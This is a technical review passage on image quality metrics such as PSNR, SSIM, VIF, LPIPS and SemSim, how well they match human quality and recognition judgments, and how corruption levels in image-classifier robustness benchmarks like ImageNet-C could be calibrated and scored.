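Most published evaluations of metrics report rank correlations with the ratings. Ponomarenko and colleagues give these for TID2013:

| Metric | Noise, blur and JPEG only | Unusual types | Types that affect colour | All 24 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| SSIM | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
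| VIF | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| FSIMc | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

FSIMc is a relative of SSIM that accounts for colour and gives more weight to edges and detail. The "unusual" types include transmission errors, brightness shifts and contrast changes. Saini and colleagues recently measured 0.76 or 0.66 for LPIPS with VGG features over all types, depending on image size.

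Correlations within one type are usually much higher. On LIVE, an older database with five distortion types, *Full-reference image quality assessment by combining global and local distortion measures* (2014) reports these:

| Distortion type | PSNR | SSIM | VIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| JPEG compression | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

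On the first TID2013 photograph, the correlation between PSNR and the ratings is 1 for blur and JPEG compression and 0.9 for Gaussian noise, but 0.5 for contrast changes and −0.9 for coloured blocks. The blocks become fewer and more garish from level to level, and viewers mind the covered area more than the colour.

Pooled correlations depend heavily on which corruption types a database includes. The University of Waterloo's *The SSIM Index for Image Quality Assessment* reports a correlation of 0.95 for SSIM on LIVE and 0.77 on TID2008. The correlations also depend on the software, since the two TID papers report 0.81 and 0.65 for SSIM on TID2008. This may be because the programs shrink the images differently before computing SSIM.

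Varga compared 29 metrics on KADID-10k. His results for each of its five levels are especially useful here, because they remove the easy comparisons between mild and severe damage:

| Metric | All levels | Level 1 only | Level 3 only | Level 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| VIF, pixel version | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
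| HaarPSI | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

HaarPSI, which compares simple wavelet responses, was one of the two best metrics overall. SSIM beat VIF with all levels combined, but VIF did better at level 5. The level 5 column is probably the better guide for a benchmark with strong corruptions. Part of the drop from the first column isn't evidence against the metrics, because a narrower range of quality lowers any correlation somewhat.

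LPIPS does better on images from learned compression methods, which can leave quite different kinds of damage. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared metrics with the human ranking of entries in a 2020 competition for learned image compression. With its sign flipped, the AlexNet version of LPIPS had a rank correlation of 0.85 with that ranking, compared with 0.21 for MS-SSIM. The correlation for PSNR was −0.14, slightly in the wrong direction.

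To find which corruption types cause a poor correlation, the builder can plot the ratings against the metric's scores for two types at a time, as Ponomarenko and colleagues do. With FSIMc, Gaussian noise and the compression of noisy pictures fall along one line, so equal scores mean roughly equal ratings. Colour saturation forms a separate cluster with scores that are too good for its ratings, and pictures with increased contrast form one with scores that are too bad. The plot also shows how far a matched level would have to move to make the ratings equal.

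### Equal errors and the validity of PSNR

Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, altered a well-known photograph of Einstein in six ways. The altered versions plainly differ in quality, yet each has a mean squared error between 306 and 313 on the 0 to 255 scale, or a PSNR of about 23 dB. The photograph is a harder case than the boat picture used to introduce SSIM.

As with the boat, SSIM distinguishes the brightness shift (0.987), but it scores Gaussian noise at 0.576 and JPEG compression at 0.580, so those two pictures match on both PSNR and SSIM. CW-SSIM, a variant of SSIM that tolerates small shifts in position, scores them at 0.814 and 0.633. The TID2013 ratings agree better with CW-SSIM, at least for the first photograph, where noise at 24 dB is rated 4.38 and JPEG compression 3.22. So even agreement between two metrics is weak evidence that people will see matched images as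 equally degraded.

Huynh-Thu and Ghanbari (2008), in *Scope of validity of PSNR in image/video quality assessment*, found that PSNR is still a valid measure of video quality as long as the content and the type of codec (the compression method) stay the same. When the content changed, PSNR's correlation with perceived quality dropped sharply. Korhonen and You, in *Peak signal-to-noise ratio revisited*, attribute much of PSNR's poor record to a systematic shift in its values when the content changes. They found that PSNR can come close to more complex metrics, or even beat them, when the content and distortion type are fixed.

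Applying every corruption to the same photographs keeps the image content fixed, but matching noise with blur still means comparing different distortion types. PSNR is therefore reasonable for spacing the five levels of Gaussian noise, but poor for deciding which of them corresponds to blur at level 3.

### Searching for pairs that expose a bad match

Random examples may miss a metric's worst mistakes. Maximum differentiation looks for them on purpose, by holding one metric fixed and pushing another as far as it will go. Wang and Bovik illustrate it with squared error and SSIM. All damaged versions y with the same squared error lie at the same distance from the original x, on a sphere with one dimension for each pixel value. With e = y − x, the search can run as follows:

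1. Start with random noise of the chosen squared error.
2. Compute the gradient g of SSIM, which is the direction of pixel changes that raises SSIM fastest.
3. Remove the part of g that would change the squared error, which leaves g − (g·e ÷ e·e)e.
4. Take a small step in that direction, then rescale e to its original length.
5. Repeat until SSIM stops rising. Then start again and step the opposite way to find the lowest SSIM.

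The search produces two pictures with equal squared error and the most different SSIM scores it could find. If viewers see a large difference in quality, squared error has missed it, whereas if they see little difference, SSIM has exaggerated it. In Wang and Bovik's example the difference is striking, which counts against squared error. A fair comparison also needs the reverse test, which holds SSIM fixed while raising and lowering the squared error.

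The pictures from such a search don't look like fog or noise. To test a proposed match, it makes more sense to search among the corrupted pictures themselves, and the averages that Becker and colleagues measured already suggest two pairs:

| Pair | Equal on | Different on |
|---|---|---|
| Fog at level 4.9 and JPEG compression at level 4.7 | LPIPS, 0.40 | PSNR, 11.8 and 24.7 dB |
| Fog at level 1 and Gaussian noise at level 3.7 | PSNR, 13.9 dB | LPIPS, 0.21 and 0.57 |

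If viewers find the first pair about equally degraded and the noisy picture clearly worse in the second, LPIPS is better at matching severity between these corruption types. Viewers may also reject both matches. A few well-chosen pairs can refute a metric, but a metric that passes may still share errors with the one it was compared against, since the search only finds cases where the two disagree.

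A builder can test the final settings by showing people the original with two matched versions, as in TID2013, and asking which version differs less from it. If the two are equally severe, people should choose each about half the time. With 100 independent choices, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so an even split in the sample is still consistent with a true preference of nearly 60 to 40. Checking the split for each photograph also helps, because noise may look worse on sky and blur worse on foliage, and these differences can cancel in the total.

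### How much a good correlation guarantees

The better metrics agree quite well with human ratings, even across many types of corruption. HaarPSI reaches a correlation of 0.89 on KADID-10k, and FSIMc reaches 0.85 on TID2013. The main part of JLD also reaches 0.85 on TID2013, although its weights were not fitted to human ratings. On a benchmark limited to noise, blur and JPEG compression, even PSNR reaches 0.91.

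Matched levels can differ considerably in perceived quality even when the metric's rank correlation with human ratings is high. For the first TID2013 photograph, the rank correlation between PSNR and the ratings is about 0.86 across the 15 versions with Gaussian noise, blur or JPEG compression, yet blur at 30 dB looks as bad as noise at 24 dB. The correlation is high because 33 dB looks better than 21 dB for all three types, but a builder matching levels needs to know how the types compare at the same PSNR.

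The databases also contain mostly milder damage than robustness benchmarks do. The most severe damage in TID2013 is at about 21 dB. By the averages of Becker and colleagues, all five levels of ImageNet-C's JPEG compression are within TID2013's range, but only the mildest level of Gaussian noise is, and every level of fog falls below it. Blur is also less of a problem, because the strongest Gaussian blur modelled on KADID-10k is nearly as severe as ImageNet-C's. Neither database includes fog, snow, frost or zoom blur, so the ratings provide no check for those types.

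Some robustness benchmarks deliberately include images that are barely recognizable. For CURE-OR, a collection of photographed household objects, Temel, Lee and AlRegib (2018) had three people set the corruption levels by eye. At level 1 the damage was visible but didn't affect recognition. At level 5 the objects were hardly recognizable, or stronger settings no longer made a noticeable difference.

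Ponomarenko and colleagues split the TID2013 pictures into thirds by human rating and computed the correlation between metric scores and ratings within each third. The correlation for VIF was 0.65 in the worst third but only 0.23 in the middle third, and for PSNR it was 0.54 and 0.26. The researchers suspect that people looking at badly damaged pictures pay less attention to visual quality than to whether they can still make out what the picture shows.

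## Checking matched levels against human recognition

Recognition matters more than perceived quality for a benchmark that keeps its object labels, but there is less human data on recognition. Rouse, Hemami and colleagues (2011) collected both kinds of judgment on the same pictures in *Estimating the usefulness of distorted natural images*.

### A scale that starts at the recognition threshold

Rouse and colleagues used nine greyscale photographs, each showing one or two main objects or a person doing something, such as an airplane, a skier or two birds in a cage. They damaged them in five ways:

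- JPEG compression
- JPEG2000 compression, which rounds wavelet coefficients
- extreme blocking, which replaces each block of 8 by 8 pixels with its average
- texture smoothing, which flattens fine texture but keeps most edges
- texture smoothing plus a high-pass filter, which also removes low frequencies, meaning the broad areas of light and shade

Applying each type of damage at several strengths produced 243 damaged pictures. In the first experiment, 82 people saw pairs of pictures made from the same photograph with different types of damage and answered the question "Which image tells you more about the content?" A statistical model converted their choices into scores, so that a larger gap between two pictures' scores means people choose the higher-scoring picture more often. Rouse and colleagues never paired two strengths of the same damage, and assumed the milder one tells people more.

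The second experiment looked for the recognition threshold, the strongest damage at which people still identify the content. Forty-six people typed descriptions of a picture as it improved step by step from an unrecognizable version. Three others compared these descriptions with the original and marked the first one that showed the writer had recognized the basic content.

Rouse and colleagues then rescaled each photograph's scores so that 0 is the recognition threshold and 100 is a compressed picture that looks identical to the original. They call the rescaled score perceived utility, or usefulness. They had measured thresholds for three of the five damage types, and these fell at statistically equivalent scores, which supports placing the types on one scale.

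The threshold may be somewhat too strict. People who first see a very damaged version of a picture tend to hold on to a wrong guess, so they may recognize the picture later than someone who had not seen that version.

### Where quality and usefulness diverge

Another 25 people rated the quality of all the pictures from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Across the 163 pictures with a usefulness of at least −15, the correlation between quality and usefulness was 0.91. Most of this agreement comes from the contrast between very bad and very good pictures. Within the middle range of quality, from 2.25 to 3.75, the correlation was 0.62. A narrower range lowers any correlation, but usefulness still varied from 21 to 115, so a picture with a middling rating could be close to unrecognizable or as useful as the original.

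The high-pass filter caused much of the disagreement. Rouse and colleagues compared equally smoothed pictures with and without it. Removing the low frequencies lowered the quality rating by 0.53 points on average and never raised it. For most photographs, the filter had no clear effect on usefulness. It made the picture of the skier more useful than the original photograph, probably because it left halos around the edges that made the figure stand out.

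Mild smoothing did lower the usefulness scores of three photographs. Rouse and colleagues suspect that viewers who found both versions equally informative chose the better-looking one. If so, the usefulness scores partly reflect quality, and the real gap between usefulness and quality is larger than measured.

The five types don't include fog or brightness changes, but these also alter the broad areas of light and shade. They probably also lower quality more than recognition, as long as enough contrast remains. If so, fog matched to blur by quality ratings would be too thin to match it in recognizability.

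### PSNR, SSIM and VIF as estimates of usefulness

Rouse and colleagues tested 17 metrics and variants against both sets of judgments. The first column of numbers below is the probability that a metric gives a better score to a randomly chosen recognizable picture than to a randomly chosen unrecognizable one, where 0.5 is chance. The typical error is the root mean squared error after fitting a straight line to the scores.

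| Metric | Separates recognizable from unrecognizable | Rank correlation with usefulness | Typical error in usefulness | Rank correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.77 | 0.52 | 34 points | 0.60 |
| SSIM | 0.92 | 0.86 | 20 points | 0.87 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.94 | 0.73 | 28 points | 0.71 |
| VIF | 0.98 | 0.96 | 12 points | 0.93 |
| NICE with Canny edges | 0.98 | 0.94 | 13 points | 0.91 |

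NICE is the paper's own contour measure. The first column slightly overstates every metric's performance, because 80 of the 243 pictures were far below the recognition threshold and easy to classify.

The typical errors are more useful for matching levels. If two pictures have the same VIF and their errors are independent, their usefulness typically still differs by about 18 points (√2 times 12.4). The difference is 28 points with SSIM and 48 points with PSNR, and 48 points is almost half the distance from the recognition threshold to a perfect picture. Averaging over many photographs cancels errors specific to single pictures, but not errors that affect a whole corruption type.

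Much of the poor performance of PSNR and MS-SSIM comes from the high-pass pictures, which they score as far too damaged. VIF is less affected because it sums information over all wavelet coefficients, most of which describe fine detail. Rouse and colleagues also built a variant, VIF*, that gives each size of detail equal weight. It predicted quality slightly better than VIF did, but scored useful high-pass pictures too low. The weighting of fine and coarse detail therefore partly determines whether VIF is better at predicting quality or recognition.

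These results are the best argument for using VIF to equalize recognizability, but the photographs show large objects, and the set has no additive noise, motion blur or weather effects. People also judged how much they could learn from a picture, which includes details beyond the object's name.

### NICE and the contours of an object

NICE, short for natural image contour evaluation, rests on the idea that people recognize objects mainly by their outlines. The single-scale version works as follows:

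1. Run an edge detector on the original and on the damaged picture, and mark every pixel as contour or not.
2. Thicken the contours by one pixel on each side, so that a slight displacement doesn't count as an error.
3. Count the contour pixels that the damage removed and those that it added.
4. Divide the total by the number of contour pixels in the thickened original.

NICE = (lost contour pixels + new contour pixels) ÷ contour pixels in the original

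If the original has 20,000 contour pixels and the damage removes 3,000 and adds 1,000, the score is 0.20. A score of 0 means the contours are unchanged.

The choice of edge detector determines what NICE counts as damage. The Sobel version measures how steeply brightness changes at each pixel, squares the result, and keeps pixels above twice the picture's average. Cutting the contrast to a fraction k multiplies every squared value and their average by k², so the same pixels pass. Apart from rounding, an even contrast cut scores 0, whereas SSIM and VIF penalize it. A score of 0 is right while the cut is reversible, but NICE would also give 0 to a cut so deep that nobody could see the object.

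Noise is a greater problem. On a plain grey picture with Gaussian noise, about 13.5% of the pixels would exceed twice the average by chance, before the detector thins its lines. Rouse and colleagues point out that people can look past a moderate amount of such noise, but NICE counts the false contours as damage. They didn't test this kind of noise, so NICE isn't ready for matching noise with other corruptions unless it uses a noise-resistant detector.

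Two of the nine photographs show a different weakness: NICE detects contours but cannot identify which ones belong to the object that matters. In the photograph of the skier, the Canny edge detector found many contours in the snow. Even slight damage erased these, so NICE scored the damaged pictures as less useful than people did. In the photograph of the caged birds, the bars stayed sharp after the birds had lost detail, so NICE scored these pictures as more useful than people did. Without these two photographs, NICE's linear correlation with usefulness rose from 0.94 to 0.97, and its typical error fell from 13 to 9 points.

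Contours also matter for VIF. When Rouse and colleagues computed VIF separately for contours and textures, the typical error was 11 points for contours and 18 for textures.

### Equal squared error, unequal recognition

PSNR gives the same score to fine-grained noise and equally strong noise in broad blotches. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) tested whether the difference matters for recognition. Fourteen people sorted low-contrast greyscale pictures into 16 object categories while noise covered one band of spatial frequencies at a time. For each band, the experimenters found the noise strength at which a person's accuracy fell to 50%. Only noise within a certain range of frequencies prevented recognition.

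This comparison is clear evidence against matching by PSNR, because the two pictures differ only in the grain size of their random noise. The same problem probably affects comparisons between corruption types. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise covers all frequencies, while much of the error from fog is a broad, even brightening.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) created larger gaps on purpose in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. Adversarial examples are pictures with small changes designed to make a classifier fail. Researchers often limit the changes by pixel distance, on the assumption that people will then still see the same object. Sharif and colleagues took 100 thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, and made two altered versions of each. Both were at exactly the same distance from the original:

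‖x − y‖₂ = 6, with pixel values from 0 to 1

A thumbnail has 3,072 colour values, so the mean squared error is 36 ÷ 3,072 = 0.0117 and the PSNR is 19.3 dB. One version started from a picture with high SSIM at that distance and the other from one with low SSIM, much as in the maximum differentiation search described earlier. Further steps then made each version fool a classifier without changing the distance. Separate groups of people chose the label for the clean thumbnails and for each version:

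| Pictures | PSNR | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 93% |
| Altered, high SSIM at the start | 19.3 dB | 89% |
| Altered, low SSIM at the start | 19.3 dB | 57% |

A second study capped the change to any single colour value at 0.1 instead. Accuracy was 91% on clean thumbnails, 79% on the version steered towards high SSIM and 36% on the one steered towards low SSIM.

Two versions of an image with equal PSNR can thus differ by 32 percentage points in recognition. Sharif and colleagues searched for bad cases, so this figure isn't an estimate of the usual gap between noise and blur. SSIM ranked the two versions correctly, which suggests it carries information about recognition that PSNR lacks.

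SSIM also has clear failures. In one example from Sharif and colleagues, photographs of two different animals have an SSIM of 0.89, while the first photograph and a noisy copy, in which the animal is still recognizable, score only 0.77. The high score matters less for a benchmark than the low one, because ordinary corruptions don't replace one animal with another.

### Recognizable reconstructions and SemSim

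Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) collected many more recognition judgments for *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, though on an unusual kind of damage. Parties that train a network together may share gradients, which are adjustments to the network computed from their pictures, while keeping the pictures private. An attacker can sometimes rebuild the pictures from the gradients. Researchers commonly measure the leak by PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS, assuming that a reconstruction closer to the original reveals more.

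Sun and colleagues attacked 14 networks on each of five datasets and had five people judge each reconstruction in their sample. For the three datasets of general objects, people picked a class from a list or answered that none applied. For CIFAR-100, the list contained 20 of the 100 classes. For faces and dog breeds, which are hard to name, people saw the original and a reconstruction together and decided whether they showed the same person or breed. The majority answer determined whether a reconstruction counted as recognizable.

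They then ranked the 14 networks by the share of recognizable reconstructions and by the average of each metric. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings, with signs adjusted so that higher always means better agreement:

| Dataset | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
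| Imagenette | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

Kendall's correlation compares the networks two at a time. Fourteen networks form 91 pairs, and a value of 0.47 means that the PSNR ranking matched the human ranking on 67 pairs and differed on 24. For SemSim on the same dataset, the split was 78 to 13. With so few networks, the correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.20, so the order of PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS within a row means little. SemSim's lead is more convincing because it holds in all five rows.

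SemSim is a learned distance whose training data are judgments of recognizability. Each training example consists of an original x, a reconstruction r that people recognized and a reconstruction u that they did not. A ResNet-50 network converts each picture into a list of features, and training reduces the loss

max(d(x, r) − d(x, u) + α, 0)

where d is the distance between the features and α a margin, set to 1. The loss reaches zero once the unrecognizable picture is farther from the original than the recognizable one by at least the margin. To score a new pair, SemSim computes the distance between the features of the two pictures. Sun and colleagues trained it on four datasets and tested it on the fifth each time, so the figures in the table don't come from familiar pictures. On CIFAR-100, it beat PSNR with as few as 50 training originals, each with 14 reconstructions.

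These results do not test matched levels directly. The correlations are based on averages for whole networks, and a metric may do better or worse at sorting single pictures. The images were also damaged by reconstruction error, which doesn't resemble fog or blur. SemSim was trained to measure whether reconstructions are recognizable, so its scores may be inaccurate for snow. Sun and colleagues warn that its performance may drop on very different data.

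The training method could still work for image corruptions. Researchers could collect recognizability labels for noise, blur, fog and compression, and train a distance on them. They would then need to test the distance on corruption types absent from the training data, just as Sun and colleagues held out whole datasets.

The privacy studies that followed have mostly adopted the conclusion without repeating the experiment on ordinary corruptions. *Enabling Privacy-Aware AI-Based Ergonomic Analysis* (2025), for example, prefers SemSim to SSIM, PSNR, VIF and LPIPS for judging how well a system disguises factory workers on video. *How Private is Private?* (2026) did collect new human judgments, from 22 people in 1,386 trials on altered faces. LPIPS had a rank correlation of 0 with how natural the faces looked. But naturalness is closer to quality than to recognition, and privacy methods change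 faces on purpose, so the result has little bearing on recognition under noise or fog.

### Why the scores miss recognition

Most metrics average over the whole frame, while recognition may depend on a small part of it. *Privacy-Preserving Autoencoder for Collaborative Object Detection* (2024) shows a picture at 28.0 dB in which private information is still visible and another at 41.4 dB in which noise hides it. If all the error falls within a share a of the frame, the PSNR inside that area is

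PSNR inside = PSNR of the whole picture + 10 · log₁₀ a

For an area that covers 0.1% of the picture, the second term is −30 dB. A seemingly harmless 41.4 dB for the whole picture would then mean 11.4 dB in the area that matters, which is worse than ImageNet-C's noise at level 4.

*Objectness Similarity* (2025) tested the effect of object size by blurring the objects in a scene one by one, from smallest to largest. SSIM and LPIPS changed sharply when the blur reached large objects. A measure that compares detected objects also changed sharply when the blur reached conspicuous ones, such as a vase on a table.

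One partial remedy is to compute the score only where the object is. *PrivHAR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of disguised people in video, measures SSIM only inside a box around the person, because the unchanged background would otherwise raise the score. A corruption benchmark could do the same wherever its dataset supplies object boxes. This matters most for uneven damage, such as frost, spatter or fog that thickens with distance. Using a box affects the score less for Gaussian noise, which covers object and background alike.

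Even a score computed inside the box doesn't account for the object's size. Rouse and colleagues cite a rule John Johnson proposed in 1958 for military imaging, which says that to recognize an object, a person must be able to make out four light and dark cycles across its smallest dimension. An object 200 pixels wide needs detail of 50 pixels per cycle, and one 40 pixels wide needs 10. A blur that removes everything finer than 20 pixels per cycle would leave the first object recognizable but not the second.

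Whether levels match also depends on how specific the labels are. Studies reviewed by Rouse and colleagues found that people can recognize a drum from low frequencies alone, but need higher ones to tell that it is a snare drum. Blur removes fine detail first, while fog weakens coarse and fine detail together. Blur and fog levels at which people recognize a dog equally often may therefore not match for ImageNet's breed labels. Rouse and colleagues' recognition threshold concerns only an image's basic content, so it is probably too lenient for such labels.

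Metrics also penalize changes that viewers can easily discount, such as the brightness shifts captured by SSIM's brightness term. When Rouse and colleagues removed that term and kept the contrast and structure terms, SSIM's linear correlation with usefulness rose from 0.85 to 0.92, and the typical error fell from 20 to 15 points. A builder who wants equal recognizability can make the same change with almost no effort. It would lower the measured severity of brightening and fog relative to blur, in line with the finding that lost low frequencies seldom reduce usefulness. The contrast term would still penalize a uniform reduction in contrast.

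A large change to an image sometimes even helps recognition. *Optimization of Visual Information Presentation for Visual Prosthesis* (Guo, Yang and Gao, 2018) simulated the coarse vision of people with an electronic eye implant. Showing the edges of the main object and reducing the background improved recognition. The resulting picture would probably have a low PSNR, since this processing changes most of the frame.

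### Testing matched levels with people

Since no metric guarantees equal recognition, the builder has to test the final settings on people. The experiments above suggest a workable design:

1. Show each person a given photograph only once, in one version, because anyone who has seen a clearer version already knows the answer.
2. Ask for a label from a list that is as fine as the benchmark's own classes, with an option for "can't tell".
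3. Include clean photographs, since people also make mistakes on those. In the study by Sharif and colleagues, they mislabelled 7 to 9% of clean thumbnails.
4. Compare accuracy between corruption types at each matched level, using the same photographs for every type.

As with quality comparisons, the number of answers limits how small a gap the test can detect. If people are right 80% of the time under both noise and blur, 400 independent answers for each give a standard error of 2.8 percentage points for the difference in accuracy. Answers from the same person or about the same photograph are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. *How Private is Private?* computes its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole raters rather than single answers, to allow for differences between people.

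A more informative test is to vary the strength of each corruption, find the setting at which human accuracy falls to a fixed value, such as 50%, and compute the metric there. If the metric equalizes recognizability, its scores at these settings will be about the same for every corruption type. If, hypothetically, accuracy fell to 50% at an LPIPS of 0.7 for noise and 0.5 for blur, people would find blurred images harder to recognize than noisy ones with the same LPIPS score. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) applies similar logic to shifts and rotations, but its thresholds mark when people notice a change, not when they can no longer recognize the object.

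Recognition tests are little help in matching mild levels. If people name 95% of the objects under both slight noise and slight blur, a wide range of settings would seem equally severe. Rouse and colleagues similarly found that as damage decreases, usefulness levels off before quality does. A builder can therefore use recognition to align the strong levels, where accuracy falls, but needs another criterion, such as perceived quality, to align the mild ones.

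## Rebuilding a benchmark on equal steps of visual information

Researchers in Toronto and Waterloo have built robustness tests based on VIF and collected human recognition data to go with them. The work began in software engineering, where Hu and colleagues wanted automatically checkable requirements for safety-critical vision systems, such as those in self-driving cars. Their principle was that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the system's either.

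### Requirements stated in visual change

Such a requirement needs a limit on the damage. The same parameter setting can affect two photographs very differently, so Hu and colleagues set the limit in terms of visual change (Δv), defined as 1 − VIF with negative values set to 0. Their original definition also sets Δv to 0 when a second metric, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, indicates that the change is invisible. Shen and colleagues later dropped this second condition.

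Each corruption type gets two requirements:

- **Correctness:** up to a limit on Δv, the system is at least as accurate on damaged pictures as on the originals.
- **Consistency:** up to a second limit, the system keeps its original label as often as it does for barely changed pictures.

The consistency requirement needs no correct labels, so an engineer can check it on pictures that nobody has labelled.

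Hu and colleagues based the limits on answers from about 2,000 participants, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. For each of eight corruption types, they used 1,000 damaged pictures, with five answers per picture. They sorted the answers by Δv, smoothed the results and set the limit at the point where a statistical test showed a drop in human performance. For frost, the limits were 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for consistency.

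Hu and colleagues report that none of 13 image classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence, but we can learn little about the classifiers from this result. ResNet-50, for example, classified 99.5% of the original images correctly and lost 0.45 percentage points under Gaussian noise. The test adds a safety margin of 1.645 standard deviations, here 1.0 point, to this loss and passes the classifier only if the total is zero or less. ResNet-50 would therefore have to be a full point more accurate with noise than without it, which is impossible when it starts at 99.5%. Stating the limit in visual change doesn't depend on this test.

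### From random settings to the area under a curve

Shen and colleagues extended the idea from a single limit to the whole range of visual change. They define robustness as a classifier's average accuracy when every Δv from 0 to 1 counts equally:

R = ∫₀¹ a(v) dv

where a(v) is the accuracy on pictures whose visual change is v. They estimate it as follows:

1. Draw a random photograph and a random parameter setting, with every setting in the range equally likely.
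2. Corrupt the photograph and compute its Δv.
3. Run the classifier and record whether its label is correct.
4. Repeat this for 50,000 pictures, sort them into 40 bins by Δv, and compute the accuracy in every bin that has enough pictures.
5. Fit a smooth curve that can fall or stay level but never rise. It starts at the classifier's clean accuracy, where Δv = 0.
6. Take the area under the curve.

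A second version of the score replaces "correct" in step 3 with "the same label as before the damage". That curve starts at 1.

Here the settings stay random and each picture is binned by its own score, whereas matching levels requires searching for a setting whose average score hits a target. The same noise can put a photograph of the sky in a high bin and one of foliage in a lower bin. The bins don't need equal numbers of pictures. Accuracy is less certain in a bin with few pictures, but that bin doesn't get less weight in the area.

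When images are sorted by score, a given bin may hold different photographs for different corruption types. Noise removes a larger share of the information from smooth photographs than from textured ones, so smooth scenes collect in the high-severity bins. If those scenes are also easier or harder to classify, the curve mixes the effect of noise with the effect of content. A benchmark builder can check for this by measuring the classifier's accuracy on the uncorrupted originals of the images in each bin. If accuracy is about the same in every bin, content isn't distorting the curve.

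Most groups have enough computing power to use the method. Shen and colleagues needed about an hour and a half on an ordinary processor to generate the 50,000 pictures for one corruption type, and 30 to 60 minutes to evaluate a model on them. Random settings make a test set harder to reproduce. Vinaykumar and Kamasani solve this for their drone benchmark by computing each random seed from the picture's identifier, the corruption type, the severity and one global number, so anyone can regenerate the same files. A benchmark with random settings could use the sample number in place of the severity when computing the seed.

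### How the area reweights five levels

An invented example shows how a benchmark's results change when it reports the area instead of a plain average. Classifier A has an accuracy of 0.80 on clean pictures, which falls as shown in the table and reaches 0 when no visual information is left. Classifier B is worse on clean pictures but holds up better under heavy damage. For simplicity, all pictures at the same level have the same visual change.

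| Point | Visual change | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Weight in the plain mean | Weight in the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.275 |
| Level 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.350 |
| Level 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Level 3 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Level 4 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| Level 5 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
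| Total loss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |

The plain mean of A's five levels is 0.42. The area is the sum of the strips under the straight lines connecting the points. The first strip is 0.55 wide and has an average height of 0.75, so it contributes 0.4125. The others contribute 0.0975, 0.0525, 0.035, 0.00875 and 0.0025. The total is about 0.61, and two thirds of it comes from the first strip.

The weights in the last column come from the widths of the strips. Each point's strip is half as wide as the distance between its two neighbours or, at either end, half the distance to its only neighbour. Level 1 counts seven times as much as level 5 because the five levels are crowded into the upper half of the scale.

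This reverses the ranking of the two classifiers. B has the higher plain mean, 0.44 against 0.42, but A has the larger area, 0.61 against 0.56. Both results are correct. The mean describes performance on the damage the builder happened to choose, while the area describes performance when all amounts of visual change are equally common.

Clean accuracy strongly affects the area, which a user may not expect from a robustness score. Dividing each area by the classifier's clean accuracy gives 0.76 for A and 0.81 for B, so B keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy. It makes sense to report clean accuracy beside the area, or to show the whole curve.

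The equal weighting is also a choice, and Shen and colleagues point out that another distribution may suit a particular use, such as one that favours heavy snow for systems in the Arctic. A builder who cares mainly about severe damage can separately report the average between Δv = 0.8 and 1, which in this example is 0.23 for A and 0.31 for B.

Five points also leave much of the curve undetermined. If we know only that accuracy never rises with damage, A's area could be between 0.55 and 0.67, and B's between 0.52 and 0.61. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from five levels which classifier has the larger area. Nearly half of A's range comes from the gap between clean pictures and level 1, and only testing pictures whose visual change falls inside that gap can narrow that part of the range.

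### How much of the scale ImageNet-C covers

Shen and colleagues found such gaps in ImageNet-C itself. For the nine types it shares with their own test set, they counted the bins of visual change that contain at least 20 pictures:

| Corruption type | ImageNet-C | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56% | 97% |
| Defocus blur | 54% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 46% | 59% |
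| Frost | 44% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 44% | 87% |
| Impulse noise | 38% | 64% |
| Motion blur | 33% | 97% |
| Glass blur | 33% | 95% |

ImageNet-C covers between 33% and 59% of the range, even though it has five times as many pictures per corruption type, which makes the minimum of 20 easier to reach. The missing parts differ by corruption type. Defocus blur has no pictures below 0.2 or above 0.8, and Gaussian noise has almost none below 0.5. An average over the five native levels therefore mostly reflects moderate damage for defocus blur and severe damage for Gaussian noise.

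These percentages are all multiples of 1/39. The published pseudocode rounds 39 × Δv down to get the bin number, so the fortieth bin receives only pictures with Δv of exactly 1. In practice there are 39 bins, each about 0.026 wide.

Under Gaussian noise, the gaps change how models compare. NoisyMix and NoisyMix_new, two networks trained to resist noise, have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C, but NoisyMix_new has the larger area. SIN, a network trained on pictures with altered textures, has higher accuracy on ImageNet-C than its variant SIN_IN_IN but a smaller area. Shen and colleagues attribute both differences to the missing pictures below 0.5. SIN_IN_IN also trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so clean accuracy may also contribute to the second difference, as it does for classifiers A and B.

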